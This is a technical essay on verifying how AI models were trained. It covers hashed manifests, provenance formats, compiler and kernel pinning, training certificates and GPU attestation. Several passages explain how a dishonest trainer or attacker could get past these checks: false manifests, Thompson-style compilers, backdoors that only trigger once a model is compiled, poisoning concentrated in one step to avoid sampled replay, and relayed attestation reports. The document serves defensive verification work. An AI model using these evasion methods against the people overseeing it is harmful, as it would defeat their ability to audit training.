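Each of the eight entries becomes a leaf of the tree, and their digests are h1 to h8, in the order shown. H(a, b) is the hash of a and b joined together. The trainer hashes neighbouring pairs to get h12 = H(h1, h2), h34, h56 and h78, then pairs and hashes those four to get h1234 and h5678. The root is H(h1234, h5678).

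Now suppose the trainer installs a patched driver that still reports version 580.10. Only the file digest in the third entry changes, and the change moves up the tree:

- h3 changes, because its entry changed.
- h34 = H(h3, h4) changes.
- h1234 = H(h12, h34) changes.
- The root changes.

The other eleven digests stay the same. Someone with both complete trees can follow the changed digests from the root to the driver in three steps. Someone with only the two roots can tell that the manifests differ, but not where. If the manifest had recorded only the version name, the root would not have changed.

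### Showing one field and hiding the rest

A trainer may be willing to show a verifier the driver version but not the cluster layout or the tuned kernels, which competitors could use. To disclose the driver alone, the trainer hands over the driver entry with h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier computes h3 from the entry, combines it with the other digests and checks that the result matches the published root. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) applies the same method to training data, so that a provider can prove that a document was in a corpus without revealing the others. The proposal was an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and expired in October 2026.

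Hashing alone doesn't hide a short field. Suppose a hidden entry names a chip, a driver, a CUDA version and a framework version. If an outsider can narrow these to 20 chips, 50 drivers, 50 CUDA versions and 20 framework versions, there are 20 × 50 × 50 × 20 = 1,000,000 possible entries. An ordinary laptop can hash them all in about a second, and the one that matches the digest is the hidden entry. Disclosing a neighbouring field makes this easier. In the example above, the proof for the driver includes h4, the digest of the firmware entry, so the verifier can start guessing the firmware without asking for anything more.

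Published designs overlook the risk that someone could guess a hashed value. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* states that hashes from the middle of its tree leak nothing about the training data. That is reasonable for data nobody could guess, but a driver version is easy to guess. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that trainers publish the accelerator type and the driver and toolchain versions in hashed form, but they don't mention a salt. If the aim is to keep these details private, a hash without a salt provides almost no protection.

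The remedy is to compute each leaf from the entry joined to a random salt of, say, 128 bits. An outsider must then guess the salt as well as the entry, which multiplies the work for each candidate entry by 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. To disclose a field, the trainer reveals the entry and its salt. The trainer still can't substitute another entry later, because that would require a different combination of entry and salt with the same digest, and nobody knows how to find one for a function such as SHA-256. All salts should have the same length, so that it is clear where the salt ends and the entry begins.

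Each field needs its own salt. If the fields shared one, disclosing the first field would reveal the salt and make every other field guessable again. To avoid storing thousands of salts, the trainer can use a keyed hash to derive each one from a single secret key and the field's name. A trainer who loses that key can no longer prove the values of the hidden fields.

A Merkle proof shows that an entry is in the tree, but not that it is the only entry of its type. A dishonest trainer could commit to two driver entries and show each verifier whichever is more convenient. The parties can prevent this by agreeing on the layout in advance, so that the driver is always the third leaf and the proof must follow the path to that position. Sharif specifies the tree construction from RFC 6962, the standard for public logs of website certificates. This construction adds different prefixes to leaves and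 inner nodes before hashing them, which stops anyone from passing off an inner node as a leaf.

### Fixing the time and linking the checkpoints

The trainer's signature on the root shows who made the commitment. A timestamp shows that the root already existed at a given time, so the trainer can't tailor the manifest after learning what the verifier will test. Sharif's draft relies on RFC 3161, under which a timestamping service signs a digest together with the time. Another option is a public log where entries can be added but not changed.

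The timestamp doesn't prove that training started afterwards. A trainer could train for a month, commit to a manifest and then release the checkpoints as if they were new. To rule this out, a verifier can wait for the signed root and then send a random number that the trainer must use to generate the initial weights. Recomputing those weights takes little computation, and if they match the trainer's, the run can't have started before the number arrived. When a run continues from an existing model, the number can determine the order of the data instead, though checking that requires rerunning part of the training.

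A trainer could also commit to many manifests for the same run and later reveal whichever one suits them. The verifier should therefore accept only one root per run, registered under the run's identifier. This rule matters more when the hashes are salted, because nobody can then tell from the roots alone that the manifests contradict each other.

Each checkpoint record should then contain the manifest's root, the step number, digests of the weights and optimizer state, and the digest of the previous record. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* proposed most of this in 2020. Its tree holds the step number, the weights, the indices of the training data used and, where necessary, the state of the random number generator for each checkpoint. The paper's list of settings includes the loss function, the optimizer and the seeds, but no hardware or software, because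 the paper assumes that the listed settings already determine the result. Including the manifest's root would also commit each record to the hardware and software.

The space the hash tree needs depends on how finely the trainer divides the weights. The 2020 paper makes each weight a leaf. By its figures, the inner nodes for a network of 134 million parameters take up just over half as much space as the weights. Sharif's draft instead hashes each layer as a unit, so the layer digests for a 96-layer model take up about 3 kilobytes per checkpoint. This coarser tree is enough for a replay, which compares whole checkpoints.

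### Formats that can carry a manifest

Trainers can use existing signed-record formats designed for ordinary software. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* divides a signed claim into a subject, which lists artifacts by digest, and a predicate, which holds the claim and has a declared type. For a training run, the subject could be a checkpoint and the predicate could be the manifest or its root. The maintainers of in-toto vet predicate types for common uses and accept proposals for new ones. The nearest precedent is a predicate from the build-tool company Gradle that records the Java toolchains used in a build. A trainer would probably have to define a similar one for accelerators and drivers.

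Sigstore is a set of tools for signing software and logging the signatures publicly. It can issue a short-lived certificate to someone who logs in with an existing account, so the signer has no long-term key to protect. The documentation for Sigstore's Cosign tool describes a generic format for data that fits no standard predicate, so a trainer could already use it to sign a manifest. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a format that uses Sigstore's file structure and covers a list of a model's files and their digests with one signature. As of June 2025, "hardware used" was still one of the details they hoped to add.

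SLSA is a set of graded security requirements for producing software, with its own in-toto predicate for describing a build. SLSA's schema has no dedicated field for an accelerator or a driver, but a trainer could fit them into fields meant for other things:

- `resolvedDependencies` accepts the name and digest of any file that the build needs, so driver and library files fit well.
- `builder.version` lists components of the build platform with their versions, but has no room for digests.
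- `internalParameters` can hold flags that the platform sets. SLSA considers these trusted and tells verifiers that they need not check them.
- Vendors may add fields of their own, but software that doesn't recognise such a field must ignore it.

A custom accelerator field has no effect unless the verifier's tools check it. The larger obstacle is SLSA's threat model. The current version, 1.2, assumes an honest build platform and does not address organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. A developer training on its own cluster is both the producer and the platform, so a verifier who distrusts the developer gains little from its SLSA record.

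A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's parts. CycloneDX, one of the main formats, is the best fit for hardware. The JSON reference for CycloneDX 1.7 has component types for devices, device drivers and firmware, and recommends listing a device and its firmware as separate components. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) adds a way to describe a model's training, with separate accounts of the declared and observed processes. It also lets the producer mark parts of the inventory as incomplete or unknown, but it defines no mechanism for enforcing accuracy or completeness.

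### A signed description can still be false

The main objection is that a signed hash proves only that nobody has changed the description since the trainer signed it. If the trainer writes "H100" but uses a different chip, the signature is still valid, and adding a timestamp, a public log or a Merkle tree wouldn't reveal the false entry.

The commitment is still useful because it fixes the claim before anyone tests it. If a replay with the exact driver and container in the manifest fails to match, the trainer has to admit that the manifest was wrong or incomplete. Without the commitment, the trainer could blame an unrecorded library and offer one revised manifest after another. But a false manifest can go undetected if nobody tests it, so several projects have tried to make the description itself more trustworthy.

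Tan and colleagues do the least to check the truth of a claim, although their list covers the most ground. They divide what a trainer should state about a run into six claims:

- the datasets, with versions and digests;
- the training code and configuration;
- the dependencies, including a container digest and library versions;
- the training settings and random seeds;
- the "compute context", meaning the accelerator type and the driver and toolchain versions;
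- the start and end times, with digests of the logs and outputs.

The trainer signs these as in-toto claims through Sigstore and attaches them to the model's digest. The digest exists only after the run has produced the model, so the claims are not a commitment made in advance. A checkpoint in the buyer's pipeline, which the paper calls a promotion gate, then examines the model and allows, quarantines or blocks it. The gate treats missing or untrustworthy records as a reason for caution, and it can scan the files for malicious code. But it does not compare the stated accelerator or driver with a real machine, so a trainer who signs a complete set of false hardware details would pass that part of the check. The four-page position paper describes plans to measure delay and coverage but has no results yet.

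In *AIBoMGen*, the training platform writes and signs the record instead of the trainer. The record combines an in-toto claim with a CycloneDX inventory. Users can't run their own code on the platform, because such code could falsify the record. In tests on one RTX 3060 GPU, producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average. This added about 3% to the shortest jobs, which trained for 13 seconds, and under 0.2% to the longest, which trained for 231 seconds. The tests varied only the number of passes through the data, so they don't show how long it would take to hash a checkpoint of several terabytes.

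These restrictions make the platform too inflexible for a developer of large models, who constantly writes new training code and custom kernels. The verifier also has to trust both the operator, who holds the single signing key, and the platform's own code, whose digest the record doesn't yet include. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. That would answer the objection for small models, but a developer that ran the platform on its own cluster would again be vouching for itself. The paper's environment snapshot consists of the container image and measurements of resource use, so it records much less than the manifest above.

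*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, an earlier prototype that relied on hardware instead. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risks, and the start-up Mithril Security released it in July 2024. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that stores digests of a machine's software as it boots and can sign them. It starts a rented machine from a fixed system image, adds digests of the base model and data to the module, fine-tunes the model, and adds digests of the resulting weights. The module then signs all the digests. A verifier's software compares the boot digests with known values, but the verifier must check the input and output digests by hand.

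Aguirre and Millet call the result "unforgeable", which is too strong. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* says that users must trust the cloud provider, which supplies a virtual version of the module, and trust that AICert's own code contains no backdoor. AICert's figure for the computing power used comes from the training library, not from a hardware measurement. The measurements Mithril describes run from the host's firmware to its operating system, with no separate entry for the GPU's firmware. Some of the input digests use SHA-1, for which researchers produced two different files with the same digest in 2017. A dishonest builder might therefore prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest. At its release, AICert supported only fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data, and no third party had audited it. Its main contribution was to show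 that a single signed record could cover a machine's software, the training inputs and the final weights.

Other projects attach more evidence to the claim. An example from SLSA (2023) combines a build record with a monitor's trace of what the machine did during the build, which is harder to fake than a form the producer fills in, if the producer doesn't control the monitor. *PAL*M* (2026) uses hardware to attest to properties of language models and their datasets, with a prototype on Intel processors and an NVIDIA H100. With such evidence, a verifier no longer needs to trust the trainer's description, but does need to trust the monitor or the chip that signs the evidence.

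## Pinning the compiler and the code that reaches the accelerator

A manifest that hashes every installed package can still miss much of the code that the accelerator runs. Some of those packages are compilers, which generate new kernels during training to suit the model's shapes and the chip.

### From Python to machine code

Take a training step in JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing. One layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero. On an NVIDIA GPU, this code goes through five forms:

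1. **Python.** The trainer writes the step as an ordinary function.
2. **StableHLO.** JAX traces the function and records its operations in StableHLO, an intermediate representation, meaning a form between source code and machine code. The layer becomes three operations, `dot_general`, `add` and `maximum`, with array shapes attached.
3. **Optimised graph.** The compiler XLA merges operations to save memory traffic, for example by putting the addition and the maximum into one kernel. For the multiplication it can call cuBLAS or generate a kernel with Triton, often after timing several candidates.
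4. **PTX.** XLA and Triton write out the generated kernels in NVIDIA's intermediate assembly language.
5. **Machine code.** NVIDIA's assembler, or the driver, translates the PTX into instructions for the particular chip.

PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, works similarly, with its own intermediate representation. Without `torch.compile`, PyTorch mostly runs kernels that came with the package, so it generates much less code during the run.

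A digest of the second form covers the mathematics of the step without the surrounding Python, but it doesn't identify the code that ran, because a trainer can save such a program and compile it later on another machine, according to JAX's *Exporting and serializing staged-out computations*. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Compatibility* guarantees that saved programs will keep their meaning for five years. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Compatibility RFC* (2022) excludes numerical accuracy from the guarantees, because the accuracy of some operations depends on the compiler and can change between its versions. A saved program can also call C++ functions outside StableHLO, which can change, though rarely, according to JAX's documentation. JAX stores the number of devices and the platform type with the program, but not the chip model or the driver version.

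### Code that appears during the run

Caches widen the gap because a run can also execute code left over from an earlier run. *Compile Time Caching in torch.compile* (Ulgen, 2024) lists what PyTorch keeps on disk: compiled graphs, machine code from Triton, the configurations selected by tuning, and decisions about which array sizes to treat as variable. By default, these files go into the system's temporary folder, which a digest of the installed packages doesn't cover.

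The machines in a cluster can also share compiled code through a Redis database, an option described in Ulgen and Larsen's *Compile Time Caching Configuration*. Each machine keeps a local copy of the entries it fetches and reuses them in later runs. PyTorch checks that the cached code matches the PyTorch version, the Triton version and the GPU. This prevents accidental mismatches but doesn't establish who compiled the code. Someone with write access to the database could probably give altered kernels to every machine in the cluster.

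The driver also generates code when it translates PTX. It caches the result in the user's home directory, and NVIDIA's *CUDA Pro Tip* explains that a driver upgrade invalidates this cache. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Environment Variables*, setting `CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT` to 1 prevents the translation, so a kernel without suitable machine code fails to load. If someone will check the run later, this error is better than running unrecorded code. The setting doesn't affect `torch.compile`, which produces finished machine code itself.

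By default, CUDA loads each kernel when the program first uses it, so an inventory taken at the start is incomplete. Setting `CUDA_MODULE_LOADING` to `EAGER` loads everything in a module at once, but it can't load a kernel that the compiler generates later for a new batch shape. The trainer therefore needs to add a digest to a log whenever new code loads.

| Where code or choices appear | What to hash | How to keep it fixed |
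|---|---|---|
| Capture of the training step | The StableHLO program or PyTorch graph for each set of shapes | Pad batches to a few fixed shapes |
| Generation of kernels | The PTX, the machine code and the compiler flags | Start from an empty cache, or load one saved cache everywhere |
| Tuning | The file of winning configurations | Load the file and treat any new entry as an error |
| Translation by the driver | The driver's files and the contents of its cache | Set `CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT` to 1 |
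| Kernel choice in closed libraries | The library file and a log of the kernels it ran | Fix the library version, shapes and memory settings |

The trainer can run a few warm-up steps before committing to the manifest. PyTorch can then export its caches as a single block of data, which the trainer hashes, lists in the manifest and loads on each machine with the same type of GPU. The trainer should turn off the shared database during the run. If a new shape still forces a compilation, the trainer can put the new kernel's digest in the next checkpoint record.

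A verifier who wants to recreate the kernels should instead set `TORCHINDUCTOR_FORCE_DISABLE_CACHES` to 1, which makes PyTorch compile everything again. Comparing the kernels one by one makes sense, since two exported caches might differ in harmless details such as the order of entries.

### Freezing the tuning choices

As described earlier, timing noise can change which kernel a tuner picks, and that choice can change the arithmetic. Kernels divide matrices into tiles. According to NVIDIA's *Stability*, which covers its Tile IR intermediate representation, the compiler may not use the tensor cores if a tile is too small or has the wrong shape. The ordinary cores add in a different order and with different intermediate precision, so the result will generally have different bits.

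OpenXLA's *Autotuning and Heuristics*, the guide to a kernel library called Tokamax, suggests saving the winners for this reason, and XLA can also write all its tuning results to a file and load them in later runs. OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)* describes two traps. When XLA keeps one file per merged operation, users must check for themselves that the results came from the right version of XLA. XLA also tunes anything missing from the saved results as usual, so a small change to the model can bring back timing noise without causing an error. New files in the tuning directory after a run are a sign that this happened.

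Saved tuning results also help a verifier who doesn't own the trainer's chip. OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* says that XLA can compile for a GPU that isn't present, using a file of the GPU's specifications, as long as the user loads saved tuning results or turns tuning off. The verifier could then compare the resulting kernels with the digests in the manifest.

Disabling tuning, as PyTorch's deterministic setting does for some kernels, is simpler but can slow training. Yang and colleagues instead built a checker that tests whether two compiled kernels always return the same bits, and connected it to Triton's tuner. The tuner can then look for the fastest kernel within one group of equivalent kernels, so timing noise can't change the result. The checker is designed never to group kernels whose outputs differ, though it sometimes separates kernels that are equivalent. It analyzes PTX and AMD's assembly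 code, so it can't rule out reordering when NVIDIA's assembler later translates the PTX.

### Rebuilding the toolchain from source

A digest identifies a compiler or library file, but only a reproducible build connects that file to its source code. Builds of the same source can differ for mundane reasons, such as timestamps in the output, different compiler options or environment variables, and uninitialised memory. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) cites a Java compiler whose output depended on where its data was stored in memory.

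PyTorch's source code is public, so others can rebuild it and try to remove differences between builds. But NVIDIA's closed-source compiler normally builds PyTorch's kernels for NVIDIA GPUs, so a successful rebuild shows only that this source code produces this file when it passes through that compiler. NVIDIA doesn't publish the full source code of libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN, so outsiders can't rebuild them. This means nobody outside NVIDIA can reproduce a complete CUDA training stack the way Debian can aim to reproduce every package it builds.

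Open compilers such as Triton and Clang can reduce how much of the toolchain is closed. Clang can compile CUDA code to PTX, but both compilers rely on NVIDIA's assembler to produce the final machine code. Yang and colleagues' reconstruction of cuBLAS multiplications, described earlier, lets a trainer replace some closed kernels with readable ones that return the same bits, but it doesn't cover the rest of the cuBLAS file.

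### Thompson's attack and Wheeler's reply

Even a perfect rebuild can mislead if the compiler is malicious. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, demonstrated this in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, which Wheeler summarises. Thompson made two changes to a C compiler. The first added a secret way in when it compiled the login program, and the second inserted both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of the compiler. He could then delete the changes from the source code and the compiler would still add them to every later version, so reading the source would not reveal the attack. Thompson used the compiler against another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

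An attacker could use the same trick on a training run, with a compiler that recognises a certain kernel and alters it. The trainer's code, PyTorch's source and even the compiler's source would all be clean.

Wheeler's reply is diverse double-compiling, an idea that he credits to Henry Spencer. It tests whether a compiler's executable file, A, matches its source code, using a second compiler, T:

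1. Compile A's source code with A itself and check that the result is identical to A. If it isn't, the build isn't repeatable and the test can't continue.
2. Compile the same source code with T. The result is a new compiler, B. Its bytes normally differ from A's because T generates different instructions, but it should behave in the same way.
3. Compile the source code again, this time with B, and compare the result with A bit for bit.

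B should behave like an untampered A, so it should turn the same source code into the same file. If the files match, A contains nothing that its source code doesn't show. The suspect compiler isn't used in the second and third steps, so it can't interfere with them. T can be slow, and can even contain malicious code, as long as it doesn't contain the same attack on A.

Wheeler tried this on a small C compiler called tcc, with the common compiler gcc as T. The first attempt failed because a bug in tcc made it generate longer instructions than necessary and two uninitialised bytes appeared in the output. After Wheeler fixed both problems, the files were identical. The test is demanding, since two harmless defects made it fail even for a very small compiler.

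Outsiders can't run the test on NVIDIA's compiler because it requires the source code. It doesn't require a rival compiler for NVIDIA's machine code, because NVIDIA's compiler runs on an ordinary processor and T only has to compile the language it is written in. Wheeler suggests that a government agency or another trusted organisation could receive proprietary source code in confidence, run the test and publish the digests of the files that passed. This could technically be done for a GPU compiler, but the vendor would have to agree and its builds would have to be repeatable.

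Without such an arrangement, a verifier can check that the trainer used the same compiler file as everyone else. This catches a trainer who modified the compiler, but not a vendor who modified it before release. Even a full test would miss malicious code that is openly present in the source. The test also can't be applied directly to a chip, because there is no simple way to check whether two chips are identical.

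### Honest compilers can change a model too

Even a benign compiler can alter a model's behaviour. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a model computes ((0.1*x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 and the compiler combines the constants in advance to produce 0.1*x* + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal but round differently. Across three image models, three unmodified compilers and two types of hardware, compilation always changed the outputs, by between about 10^−12 and 10^−6, but it changed no labels on 100 randomly chosen test inputs.

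The team then showed that an attacker can exploit such tiny differences. They made models that behaved normally and passed four backdoor detectors before compilation. After an official, unmodified compiler compiled them, inputs containing a trigger always produced the attacker's chosen result, while ordinary inputs gave the same predictions as before. The team also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which nobody had tampered with, and for 31 of them found inputs whose prediction changed after compilation. This result is less worrying because the search looked for inputs on which the model was almost evenly split between two answers.

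These experiments show that a clean test result for the weights may not hold for the compiled model that users receive. The developer should therefore record the compiler, its options and the generated kernels again at deployment, and test the compiled version. The experiments compiled finished models, so they don't show that a compiler can plant a backdoor during training.

The differences between tuned versions of one kernel, which Yang and colleagues analysed in 2026, are a milder form of the same problem.

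### Training Witnesses

The designs in the previous section mostly hash files. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead hashes the function that performs a training step and checks that the trainer kept using it. The system, released in September 2026, runs alongside training on the trainer's machine and writes a signed certificate. A verifier can check the certificate on a single processor core, without repeating any training.

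The system first exports the training step as a closed function. This takes the weights, the optimizer's state and a batch of data, and returns new weights and a new state. Nothing else can enter, so the step can't read undeclared data from a hidden file. The system also measures the function's size, because a trainer could otherwise store a dataset inside it as constants. The certificate's first record contains the function's hash, a hash of the starting weights and optimizer state, and a random number that is valid for one attempt. Each step then adds to the certificate:

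1. Before the update, the system records digests of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch.
2. After the update, it records digests of the new weights and state.
3. It uses these digests and a secret to decide whether to check the step. The trainer can't predict the decision, which selects about 1% of steps.
4. If it selects the step, it restores the earlier state, runs the committed function again and compares the results.
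5. It signs each record together with a digest of the previous one. Every signing key works once and then produces the next key.

Hashing billions of weights at each step would take too long, so the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower random matrix and hashes the product, which the paper calls a sketch. It also stores hashes of short stretches of the training text, so a verifier can check whether a particular passage was in the data.

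Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their reference run trained a model with 2.02 billion parameters split over two NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and it took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. In tests on altered data, checking 1% of the steps detected nearly every attack large enough to matter by the standards of earlier poisoning research.

Those attacks were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch. If the trainer puts all the undeclared data into one step, the verifier has only a 1% chance of checking that step. The trainer would then have a 99% chance of escaping detection on the first attempt, although Liu and Sharma argue that repeating a run until the cheating escapes would take about 100 attempts. A verifier worried about small, concentrated changes needs to check far more than 1% of the steps.

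The formal guarantee is weaker still against someone who edits the weights directly, because they can look for a change that leaves the sketch the same. The proof shows that any such change must alter some minimum number of weights, and the system compares one random weight exactly when it checks a step. If the minimum is 1,000 weights out of 2 billion, the guaranteed chance of detection in a given step is 0.01 × 1,000 / 2,000,000,000, or one in 200 million. The sketch did better in experiments. When the researchers optimised a 100-million-parameter model to evade it, it still detected every altered model they reported.

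To save memory, the system recovers the old weights during replay by subtracting the update from the new ones. In floating point, this doesn't always return the original values. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.0123 rounds to 1.01, and subtracting 0.0123 gives 0.998 instead of 1.00. The paper claims that every honest run will pass, but its proof doesn't account for this rounding, so it is unclear whether the claim holds.

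#### The obfuscated measuring program

The trainer's own machine carries out the replays, so the verifier must trust the program that selects them, compares the results and signs the records. Liu and Sharma's formal proof assumes a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly. The working system uses an obfuscated program instead, for speed. This program hides its keys and logic inside code meant to be too tangled to understand, and it measures the rest of the software to detect changes. The reported overheads apply to the version with the obfuscated program.

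The whole certificate then depends on the trainer being unable to take the program apart, copy its code or imitate it. That is a strong assumption, because the trainer has the program on their own machine and unlimited time to study it. Liu and Sharma cite a 2003 design for hiding encryption keys in software, but cryptographers soon published a way to extract the keys from it. The same attack may not work on Witnesses, but the technique's history is a reason for caution. In the only security test described, an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 spent eight hours trying to forge a certificate and failed. Liu and Sharma acknowledge that this was not a professional audit and don't claim that the program is exhaustively secure.

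The program also shares a Python process with the trainer's code. It hashes the Python functions it calls, rejects risky operations in them and must be loaded before the libraries it protects. The paper describes these defences as "best-effort". It also assumes that the attacker has only user-level control of the training process, whereas a developer with its own cluster also controls the operating system and the driver. The program may be good enough for research groups that want to make honest comparisons, which is the paper's main purpose, but a verifier facing a determined developer shouldn't rely on it alone.

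#### What the function's hash leaves out

The function's hash fixes less of the toolchain than the paper's wording suggests. An appendix calls the exported step a "compiled binary", but the standard JAX export function it names outputs StableHLO, which XLA, the assembler and the driver must still turn into machine code. For PyTorch, the appendix names an ahead-of-time export whose output might contain finished kernels, but it doesn't specify what the hash covers. The certificate includes the measuring program's build and the protocol's settings, but has no field for the driver, the GPU's firmware or the chip model.

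The replays don't fill this gap, because they run on the same machine as the original steps. If a modified driver changed the arithmetic in the same way every time, the original and the replay would match. The certificate is therefore evidence that the trainer used the declared function on some machine, but it doesn't identify the machine or the toolchain below the function.

A trainer could add the manifest's root digest to the first record, which has room for information about the session. That would commit the trainer to a description of the driver and chip before training starts, but the description would still be unverified. The measuring program could read the driver and chip details itself, but only from the operating system and driver, which the trainer controls.

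## Having a machine prove its own configuration

Remote attestation gets a description of a machine from its hardware instead of from an operating system that the trainer controls. A chip computes digests, called measurements, of the software that loads on it, then signs them with a key that the machine's owner should be unable to read.

RFC 9334, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, defines the roles. The attester is the machine that describes itself, and its signed measurements are the evidence. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the published digests of approved firmware and software. It passes the result to a relying party, which decides how to act on it. An agency that checks a training run can do the comparison itself or leave it to a service run by the chip maker, in which case the service is the verifier and the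 agency is the relying party.

### One server, step by step

For example, the trainer might work inside a confidential virtual machine on a server with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100. A confidential virtual machine is a kind of trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory to keep out the host's administrators. Intel's technology for this is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

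NVIDIA hasn't published a full specification of the GPU's side. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced much of it together from patents, talks, the open-source part of the driver and their own experiments. Combined with Intel's part, the process runs like this:

1. The virtual machine boots. Each program computes the digest of the next one and records it in a protected register before starting it. This is called measured boot.
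2. The GPU boots. Its security processors check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
3. The driver in the virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU. Both follow SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets devices identify themselves, report measurements and agree on encryption keys.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
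5. Software in the virtual machine passes the nonce to the GPU. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and 64 measurement records.
6. The software, or an online service run by NVIDIA, checks the GPU's certificates and signature, then compares the records with NVIDIA's reference values.
7. The software asks the processor for a signed report of its own, called a quote. The quote contains the virtual machine's measurements, and the software adds a digest of the nonce and the GPU's evidence.
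8. The verifier checks the quote's signature, compares the measurements with the manifest, and accepts or rejects the machine.

The nonce stops the trainer from reusing an old report. Without it, the trainer could save a report while the approved software was running, install different software, and send the saved report whenever the verifier asked.

Measured boot relies on registers that software can add to but not overwrite. To record a digest *d*, the hardware replaces the register's value *r* with H(*r*, *d*). If the firmware, the boot loader and the core of the operating system have digests *f*, *b* and *k*, the register ends at H(H(H(0, *f*), *b*), *k*). A malicious operating system can add more digests after it starts, but its own digest is already in the register, and nobody knows how to find additions that would restore the approved value. The verifier also receives a log of the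 individual digests and recomputes the chain from it. Some registers include settings that differ between machines, so NVIDIA publishes reference values only for the registers that stay the same, according to its *TPM Reference Measurements*.

The GPU's signature depends on a chain of keys. NVIDIA burns a unique device key into each GPU during manufacture. At boot, the GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the device key. Three more certificates connect the device key to NVIDIA's root certificate, for five in all. Gu and colleagues explain that the checking software uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

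The reference values also come from NVIDIA. The company generates them whenever it builds a driver or a VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU), according to its *Introduction* to the service that distributes them. A verifier who distrusts NVIDIA therefore needs other evidence.

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the resulting verdict contains an overall result and separate entries for the nonce, the signature, the certificates and the comparison with the reference values. The overall result shows that the GPU is running a genuine NVIDIA release, but the verifier also has to read the version entries to find out whether it is the release in the manifest.

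### What the GPU's report covers

| Item | In the GPU's evidence? | Where else to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model and unique identifier | Yes | |
| VBIOS | Yes, version and measurements | |
| Firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU | Yes, measurements | Disk image |
| Hardware fuses and security settings | Yes, including secure boot and debugging | |
| Driver | Version name only | Disk image, signature check at boot |
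| CUDA libraries, framework, compilers | No | Disk image |
| Kernels generated during the run | No | Log kept by the program that loads them |
| Flags and environment variables | No | Program that launches the run |
| Training code, data and weights | No | Disk image, or hashes taken as training uses them |

According to *PAL*M*, the settings the H100 attests to include confidential mode, though NVIDIA's list of claims has no separate entry for it.

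The driver entry is easy to misread. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the measurements still matched the reference values after they loaded a modified version of the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the operating system. According to the reply, the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." The patched driver in the earlier manifest example, which still reported version 580.10, could therefore also pass the GPU's attestation.

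The report also describes only the state of the GPU. An H100 with perfect measurements may have done none of the training.

### Measuring the rest on the CPU side

The processor's quote can fill most of these gaps, because it covers whatever the virtual machine measured as it started. The simplest way to include the toolchain is to put it on a read-only disk. Linux's dm-verity feature builds a Merkle tree over the disk and checks each block against the tree when a program reads that block. If the tree's root hash is in the boot settings the machine measures, a single digest in the quote covers the driver, the CUDA libraries, PyTorch, the compilers and the training scripts.

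For files that change, Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes each file as a program opens it and adds the digest to a register. Secure Boot is a weaker option. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, it lets a virtual machine load only GPU drivers that the distribution has signed. It would have blocked the forum user's module, but it would still allow an older signed driver, so the verifier also needs the driver's digest.

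Generated kernels are harder to cover because they don't exist at boot, and some go straight from the compiler's memory to the GPU without being saved as files. The program that loads them must hash each one and add the digest to a register that can be updated while the virtual machine runs, such as those TDX provides. This loader must itself be on the measured disk, and the trainer can't have an administrator's login to the virtual machine, since an administrator could bypass the loader after the quote. Unlike on the *AIBoMGen* platform, the trainer can still run any code, as long as the loader hashes it first.

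Training data raises a different problem. A large dataset stays on an ordinary disk, where the host could change a record after software has hashed it and before training uses it. *PAL*M* therefore hashes each record at the moment training reads it. A chain of hashes would give a different value for every random reading order, so the system uses a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number in a large finite field and multiplies the numbers. For records *a*, *b* and *c*, the result is

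h(*a*) × h(*b*) × h(*c*),

which is the same in any order. The system joins each record to its position in the dataset before hashing it, so the host can't swap two records unnoticed. But the hash doesn't reveal the order in which training used the records, and that order affects the weights. A trainer who wants the run to be replayable has to commit to the order separately, or to the seed that generates it.

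### Tying the two reports to one machine and one session

Suppose a trainer owns two servers. Server A does the training on a GPU with confidential mode switched off. Server B has a genuine H100 in the approved state and sits idle. When the verifier's nonce arrives, A forwards it to B, and B's GPU signs a fresh, valid report. The verifier receives valid reports for A's processor and B's GPU, both with the right nonce, although the GPU that did the training never produced a report.

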